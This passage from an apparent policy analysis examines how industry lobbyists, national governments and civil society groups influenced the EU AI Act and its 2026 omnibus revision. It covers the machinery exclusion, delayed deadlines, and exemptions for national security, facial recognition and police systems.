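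Industry groups wanted to move machinery to Section B. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, proposed moving all of Section A there. Finland's comments in the Council of the EU document mention Orgalim's proposal by name. Finland saw a possible reduction in paperwork but also a shift away from common rules for all sectors, and said only that the idea needed discussion. This is a rare case in which a government's own submission shows that a lobby group's request had reached it.

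Germany's position developed over more than a year. In March 2025, the parties forming its new coalition were already discussing a more "innovation-friendly" Act, according to Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government's bid to water down AI Act* (2025). That October, the government asked for a one-year delay and for terms matching those in the EU's Machinery Regulation, as heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reported. But it had also warned against any fundamental change to the Act's structure, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shakeup*.

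By April 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz was asking for something much closer to a fundamental change. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* reports that he appeared alongside Siemens executives at the Hannover Messe trade fair and called for freeing industrial AI from the EU's "regulatory straightjacket". Lawmakers from his coalition partner, the Social Democrats, wrote to German members of the European Parliament urging them to oppose exemptions for particular sectors, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*.

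The evidence that a government moved towards what industry asked for is therefore stronger here than in 2023. It is still unclear how far companies caused the move, because Merz's coalition had wanted to loosen the Act from the start.

### Did the Council or the Parliament decide it?

Other governments were less enthusiastic. In February, ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked the EU to clarify how the Act overlaps with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. Their request stopped short of taking machinery out of the Act, and not all of them later supported Merz.

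Spain joined Denmark and Slovenia in opposing the change in a non-paper, *Simplification Without Deregulation*. The three governments argued that under Section B, duties such as quality management, registration and incident reporting would no longer apply. They found that the Machinery Regulation, unlike the AI Act, does not specify how manufacturers should manage the data behind an AI system. They also pointed out that the EU was delaying the Act because its technical standards were late, and that separate standards for each sector would take even longer.

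On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had refused to weaken the rules on industrial AI at all. Germany had evidently not persuaded the Council.

The Parliament wanted a larger change than the Council did. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) reports that the Parliament's negotiators had judged an earlier Council offer insufficient. Bracy (2026) reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that talks that began on 28 April broke down after 12 hours because the Parliament was pushing to move the product laws to Section B and the Council refused. The Parliament was also divided. Its centre-right negotiator, Arba Kokalari, demanded that the Council get serious about cutting bureaucracy, while her Social Democratic counterpart, Brando Benifei, warned that a complete shift would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance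 logics".

The chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published an open letter just before the next round of talks. According to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*, they warned of deindustrialisation and asked for industrial AI to be free of overlapping rules. They also asked for better use of data, protection of intellectual property and easier mergers. The TÜV Association, which represents testing companies, argued for keeping one set of rules for all products. The chief executives' letter was well timed, because the ambassadors were due to set a new mandate on the morning of the talks, but its requests were too broad to explain why the negotiators chose any particular clause.

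The deal followed on 7 May. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports that it excluded machinery from the AI Act "following calls from businesses" such as Siemens and ASML. This wording establishes that the exclusion came after the calls, but not that the calls caused it.

The Parliament's pressure is enough to explain why the Council made a concession. German pressure may explain why the concession covered only machinery, one of the twelve product laws, when the Parliament had pushed for a general move. Germany may also have had influence in both the Council and the Parliament. Merz's party belongs to the European People's Party, the largest group in the Parliament, and the Green lawmaker Kim van Sparrentak called the breakdown in April a "German EPP coup". If she was right, companies that lobbied Berlin may have affected the law more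 through the Parliament than through the Council.

### VDMA's paper and Germany's comments

The German mechanical engineering association, VDMA, wrote a short paper on the Cypriot presidency's compromise proposal. VDMA's main demand was to move at least the Machinery Regulation to Section B. If lawmakers could not agree on a substantial simplification, it preferred the original law to a "halfway solution". It then went through the proposal point by point, so it must have known the draft's contents while talks were still under way.

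Germany's comments look similar at first sight. Both texts propose a clause to settle conflicts between the AI Act and more specific product laws, and both propose matching the definition of "safety component" to the one in machinery law. That definition helps determine which AI systems count as high-risk.

The German lobby register shows that VDMA sent the paper to the labour and economy ministries on 22 April 2026. Germany's comments were due on 26 February and went to the other delegations on 5 March, so the paper cannot have influenced them.

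The wording differs as well. Under Germany's clause, a manufacturer would be "deemed" to meet the AI Act's requirements if it met product rules "with the same objective". VDMA wanted the Act not to apply to the extent that a more specific law covered the same risks, and took its wording from the Machinery Regulation. Germany also proposed letting manufacturers meet most of the Act's quality management duties by following a procedure in machinery law, which VDMA's paper does not mention. Spain supported Germany's conflict clause in February, but only if the product law was at least as detailed as the AI Act. In line with that condition, Spain later argued against the "same objectives" test in a non-paper with Denmark and Slovenia.

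There is one sign of earlier contact. Germany wrote in February that it was examining the effects on industrial companies because of "recent questions arising from the industry". It did not say who had raised these questions, and VDMA may well have been among those who did. The only older paper in VDMA's register entry on the AI Act dates from March 2025 and went to members of the Bundestag, not to the government.

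VDMA got its main demand in substance, since machinery law now governs AI in machines. For a transition period, manufacturers may still use standards developed for the AI Act to show compliance with the Machinery Regulation, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). The Next Web describes a narrower exemption, which would leave AI under the Act if its failure could directly endanger health or safety. Taylor Wessing's account fits better with Reuters' report that machinery is exempt.

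VDMA was less successful with other products. It had criticised the presidency's plan to let the Commission limit the Act through implementing acts, because the Council would have little power to stop them. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver and co-author, 2026) reports that the deal limits the Act where product laws contain comparable AI rules, and that it apparently lets the Commission exclude more systems later without a new law. This resembles the presidency's plan more than VDMA's alternative.

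Nobody outside the ministries could have made this comparison in time. The register's 29 June version, preserved by the Bundestag (2026), lists only the 2025 paper. The April paper appeared on 30 June, almost ten weeks after VDMA had sent it and nearly eight weeks after the deal. PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reported that the association had publicly called for an end to "double regulation" during the talks, so its general aim was already known. But its proposed wording and the names of the two ministries became public too late for anyone to respond.

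### The delays

The omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in fields such as employment, education and policing, sixteen months later than before. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, a year later than before.

Lobbying of the Council explains very little of this. The Commission's proposal already set both dates as final deadlines and allowed an earlier start once standards and guidance were ready. The Council replaced this mechanism with fixed dates, and the Parliament agreed to those dates before the talks broke down over machinery.

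Governments changed their views on a delay. *EU countries divided over potential AI Act pause* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in September 2025 Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and Latvia opposed a pause, while Germany, France and Italy were noncommittal. By February 2026, Germany wanted a fixed 12-month extension for all high-risk systems, a shorter delay than many of those systems got in the final law. Austria still preferred to start on time and delay only the penalties. Estonia supported a delay because the standards had taken longer than expected, a reason that did not depend on any company's lobbying.

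The fixed dates also show that similar wording can be misleading evidence of copying. The presidency had put fixed dates into its text by 18 February. BDI's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a paper from Germany's main industry federation, called for "predictable timelines" on 23 February. Germany's comments, due three days later, asked for "fixed predictable timeline extensions", and Ireland used the same four words.

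## What civil society groups asked of the Council, and what they obtained

While companies mainly lobbied governments about the rules for businesses, civil society groups put much of their effort into the rules for governments themselves, especially for police, border and security agencies. This made the Council hard to persuade, because its member governments were negotiating limits on themselves.

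Three organisations were central to the campaign. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups. Access Now, one of its members, campaigns on digital rights worldwide. AlgorithmWatch, which has offices in Berlin and Zurich, investigates how companies and public authorities use automated decisions. The three worked with groups that represent undocumented migrants and disabled people, according to EDRi's *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*. In November 2021, 123 organisations signed a joint statement.

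### Letters to governments and public appeals

The coalition wrote directly to governments on 17 October 2022, seven weeks before ministers adopted the general approach. Its letter, Fair Trials' *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022), went to Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitisation, and to the EU's other telecoms and digital ministers. That copy lists ten organisations. The copy in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections* lists an eleventh, Amnesty Tech. Among other things, they asked ministers to:

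- ban remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces) for all users, both live and on recordings;
- replace the exclusion of national security with an exclusion of systems outside the scope of EU law;
- delete a new Article 6(3), under which some systems in high-risk fields would not count as high-risk;
- remove the exemptions that would keep police and migration authorities' systems out of a public database;
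- keep the Commission's broad definition of AI.

Access Now and AlgorithmWatch had already made the last request in 2021, when they warned in AlgorithmWatch's *Protect people's rights, don't narrow down the scope of the AI Act!* that a narrow definition of AI would miss simple software with serious effects. The 2022 letter gave the example of SyRI, a Dutch system that used a spreadsheet and a script to produce risk profiles of people. The Council narrowed the definition despite these objections.

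Civil society groups sent a second letter to the governments' representatives in the Council on 29 November 2023, a week before the last trilogue. EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023) counts 16 signatories, but the copy posted by the European Network Against Racism, *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), names 15. The groups wanted a full ban on remote biometric identification in public places, no "arbitrary exemptions" for national security, migration control and law enforcement, and full public accountability for the riskiest uses.

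Most of the other statements were public appeals to all the institutions. In July 2023, 150 organisations signed Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* (2023), which repeated the earlier demands and asked negotiators to remove the Council's exceptions. In September, 115 associations and individuals signed a statement on police technology, according to Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations*. On 8 December, the last day of the talks, 70 groups and 34 experts told negotiators not to "trade away our rights", according to Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023). None of these letters and statements shows whether a ministry met the groups or answered them.

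By the groups' own account, the Parliament was more receptive than the governments. Access Now, EDRi and ten others wrote to it in October 2023 asking it to "stand strong" (Access Now, *EU*, 2023), and the December letter supported the Parliament's position on bans over the governments'. EDRi's *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024) says that member states "bullied" the Parliament into dropping protections. The Parliament did differ from the governments, but somewhat less than these accounts suggest. It wrote its own version of the self-assessment rule that the groups opposed. According to Henning's *The Member States' Wish List*, one of its lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache, also seems to have backed the Council's demands on policing for a time.

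### National security

Slovenia's presidency added the exclusion of national security in November 2021. Its progress report, published by the Council of the EU, justified the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. This rule is in Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, though the report cites the wrong treaty. EDRi's earlier account correctly credits Slovenia with the exclusion, but in 2024 EDRi wrote that France had introduced it during its own presidency. In 2022, France actually added an urgency rule that let police start using a high-risk system before a national authority had approved it.

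The groups replied that the treaty does not justify excluding a whole category of systems in advance. According to AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), governments should have to justify each exception, in line with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. A September 2023 letter published by Amnesty International (2023) gave a practical reason for distrust: some member states had used the spyware Pegasus against journalists, civil society and opposition politicians. In 2022 the groups had proposed a compromise, in which they accepted that some security work lies outside EU law and would have left courts to decide how much, but by July 2023 they wanted the exemption removed.

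The best evidence of what governments said in private comes from the journalists' group Investigate Europe. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings and on interviews with participants in the negotiations. On 18 November 2022, the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France.

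The text the Council put forward in the final trilogue explicitly excluded only systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, and otherwise left governments' powers over national security untouched. The adopted law also excludes systems developed or used solely for national security, whether by a public authority or a company.

Maggiore and colleagues overstate the exemption's effect when they write that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on protests. Ordinary police work is not solely a matter of national security, and other laws still apply. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told them that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal, because national constitutions also protect rights. The researcher Plixavra Vogiatzoglou told them that the exemption conflicts with the Court's judgments on telecoms data. She may well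 be right, though she signed the groups' letter of 8 December 2023 and so is not a neutral source.

### Facial recognition in public places

The Commission had proposed to ban police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that Slovenia later widened. On the day ministers adopted the general approach, AlgorithmWatch's *EU* (2022) complained that the ban still covered only live identification by police and their contractors, leaving out private companies, other authorities and searches of stored video. The groups thought every such use in public violated people's rights, and feared that a partial ban would make the remaining uses look legitimate. Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* called the result "a guidebook" for using the technology.

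Pingen reported that the Council's public justification was that the rules had to reflect the particular nature of police work. In private, governments argued over how far the exceptions should go. Minutes from late November 2023 show that France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary asked for a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition. Greece wanted prisons and border zones excluded from any ban.

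Under the final law, police may use live facial recognition where "strictly necessary" to find victims, prevent a terrorist attack or locate suspects in 16 types of crime. They normally need an impact assessment, a database entry and prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. The Council's trilogue text, which Henning published in full, contained similar safeguards but listed 19 types of crime, so the Parliament seems to have shortened the list slightly. Governments can also ban the technology in their own countries, which EDRi gave as one reason for not wanting the whole Act rejected.

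The groups fared worse on searches of recorded video. The Parliament wanted to require police to get a judge's approval, while the Council wanted only to classify the systems as high-risk and have users notify the authorities. According to first reports, the December deal limited searches to people convicted or suspected of serious crimes. The German liberal lawmaker Svenja Hahn then objected that the legal text of 22 December let police search without court approval, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*. AlgorithmWatch read one clause of the final law as allowing searches on mere suspicion of any crime. If they are right, governments took back some of their concessions when the legal text was drafted.

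### Exceptions for police and migration authorities

The groups wanted police and migration authorities to register their high-risk systems publicly, as other public bodies must. They argued that people under investigation or seeking asylum have the least power to challenge a decision, so outsiders need to know which systems the authorities use. The groups also wanted bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition and the profiling of individual migrants.

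Governments wanted to protect "sensitive operational data", and several valued the tools themselves. Spain's ambassador, who chaired Coreper at the time, told colleagues in October 2023 that predictive policing was "an important tool". Ireland, Czechia and Finland argued against a complete ban a month later. On 29 November, Denmark's ambassador said that a ban on emotion recognition should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination, while the groups demanded the opposite in a letter dated the same day. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar position to Denmark's.

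France wrote to the Council on 24 November about biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as religion or political opinion. It said police should be able to search for someone wearing a badge or accessory that expresses a belief, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

The final law bans emotion recognition at work and in education, but police and border authorities may use it. Police also have an exception to the ban on biometric categorisation. The law bans some predictive policing, although Maggiore and colleagues say only that it permits the practice with human oversight. Police and migration authorities must register limited information about their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the database. The AI in the EU's large migration databases does not have to comply until 2030.

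### Who decides whether a system is high-risk?

The Commission's proposal classed a system as high-risk if its purpose was on a list that included screening job applicants and deciding who gets welfare benefits. The Council excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament counted listed systems as high-risk only if they posed a "significant risk", and required developers who thought theirs did not to notify a national authority, which would have three months to respond. Amnesty International (2023) set out the Council's and Parliament's versions in a joint statement.

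On 7 September 2023, 118 organisations asked EU legislators to restore the Commission's wording. Aszódi (2023) wrote in *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* that the changed wording would let a company decide for itself whether the law applied to it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, helped write EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023), which took the campaign to members of the Parliament. The Parliament's legal service also criticised the rule for leaving companies "a high level of subjectivity", according to a document that Investigate Europe obtained.

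Governments had worried since 2021 that the Act would be too complex and costly for small businesses, which probably explains why they wanted a filter. Company lobbying may also have influenced them. Microsoft asked in a 2023 paper for fewer systems to count as high-risk, and BusinessEurope praised the Council's approach to classification. But the Council's filter was already in the draft by October 2022. AlgorithmWatch blames "heavy industry lobbying" for the filter but does not name a company that proposed it to a government.

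The final Act kept the filter. In return, a provider that judges its own system not to be high-risk has to register it and explain that judgement, unless it supplies the system to police or migration authorities.

| Dispute | The groups' demand | Council position | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | No blanket exclusion | Exclude it from the Act | Excluded |
| Live facial recognition in public | Ban for all users | Ban for police only, with exceptions | Ban for police only, with exceptions, including 16 types of crime |
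| Facial recognition on recordings | Ban | High-risk duties | Allowed, with conditions |
| Police and migration systems | Public registration | Exemptions from registration | Limited registration, hidden from the public |
| Self-assessment of risk | Delete the filter | Exclude "purely accessory" systems | Filter kept, usually with public registration |

The groups did better on issues where governments had less at stake. Some public bodies and companies that use high-risk AI must now assess its effects on fundamental rights, and people can complain to an authority. AlgorithmWatch says the coalition "successfully convinced" the institutions of the need for these assessments. The Parliament had proposed them, so the groups probably owe this success more to the Parliament than to the Council.

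The Council accepted a few of civil society groups' ideas. Slovenia's text extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, as EDRi had asked, and the Council had added a right to complain by the time of the October 2022 letter. Germany's government agreed with the trade union federation DGB that member states should be able to make their own rules for AI at work. The Council had not accepted this when the DGB commented on its position, but Article 2(11) of the final Act allows national rules that protect workers better.

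### Why the security exceptions are a hard case

Maggiore and colleagues attribute the security exceptions partly to "secret lobbying" by France and other governments. These governments had reason to resist limits whether or not companies lobbied them, because their own authorities wanted to use the powers under negotiation. Spain and the Netherlands already used predictive policing, and France had authorised AI video surveillance for the Paris Olympics.

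In late 2022 Germany wanted to take public authorities' use of AI out of the Act and regulate it in a separate law, according to *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* (2023). Sources in the German government and parliament told AlgorithmWatch that the interior ministry was behind this demand and was also pushing for looser limits on facial recognition. AlgorithmWatch adds that the Council's text of 19 October contained exceptions for police and migration soon after Germany had asked for them. However, the groups had objected to such exceptions in their letter two days earlier, so at least some were already in an older draft.

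EDRi blames lobbying by "industry and security forces". Security companies stand to gain from the national security exclusion because it also covers private suppliers. In Investigate Europe's documents, the closest evidence of a link to industry is France's warning on 15 November 2023 that companies might move abroad if the Act did not permit wider use of these technologies. The argument may have come from a company, but the minutes do not record its source. Any contacts between security companies and interior ministries could have left records outside Coreper's minutes.

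### The AI omnibus

Before the Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, more than 133 organisations and experts urged it not to reopen the Act. Once the proposal reached the Council and the Parliament, the groups concentrated on Article 49(2), which requires providers to register systems they have judged not to be high-risk. The Commission wanted to delete this requirement.

EDRi reported that sixty signatories, including independent public authorities, wrote to members of the Parliament, representatives of the member states and two commissioners to oppose the deletion. The signatories also included trade unions, according to CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*. The letter, epicenter.works' *A call to EU legislators*, argued that nobody outside a company would know that the company had exempted itself, and that careless providers could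 undercut responsible ones.

Both the Council and the Parliament rejected the deletion. This is the clearest case of the Council siding with these groups against the Commission, though no published evidence shows that the letter changed a government's mind. The final deal kept the duty but reduced the information that providers must enter in the database. As EDRi (2026) complained, both institutions agreed to drop details such as the countries where a system is on sale and the reason for the exemption. The database will not be ready until mid-to-late 2027, according to *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026).

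In a letter of 15 April 2026, 41 organisations asked the Parliament, the Cypriot presidency and the member states to reject the omnibus altogether. Neither BEUC nor a trade union signed it. The signatories objected that the Commission had produced no impact assessment, and that the changes would make it harder for bodies that protect fundamental rights to get documents directly from companies and authorities. The Council had agreed its mandate a month earlier, so governments were unlikely to abandon the law. Amnesty International's *EU* repeated the groups' call for rejection after the deal of 7 May. Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) reported that ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May.

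*The AI Omnibus*, a later analysis from AlgorithmWatch, also opposed the delays and the change for machinery. It argued that machinery law deals with physical safety and could miss AI that monitors workers or sets their pace.

The omnibus added one ban, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexualised images of people without their consent. The ban followed a scandal over such images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In a statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, called the ban on "nudification" apps a key part of the Parliament's mandate. It was not a concession to the campaign by civil society groups, which agreed that the harm was severe but objected to adding a ban at the last minute when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited uses. The groups also pointed out that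 the same law still let authorities use emotion recognition on migrants.
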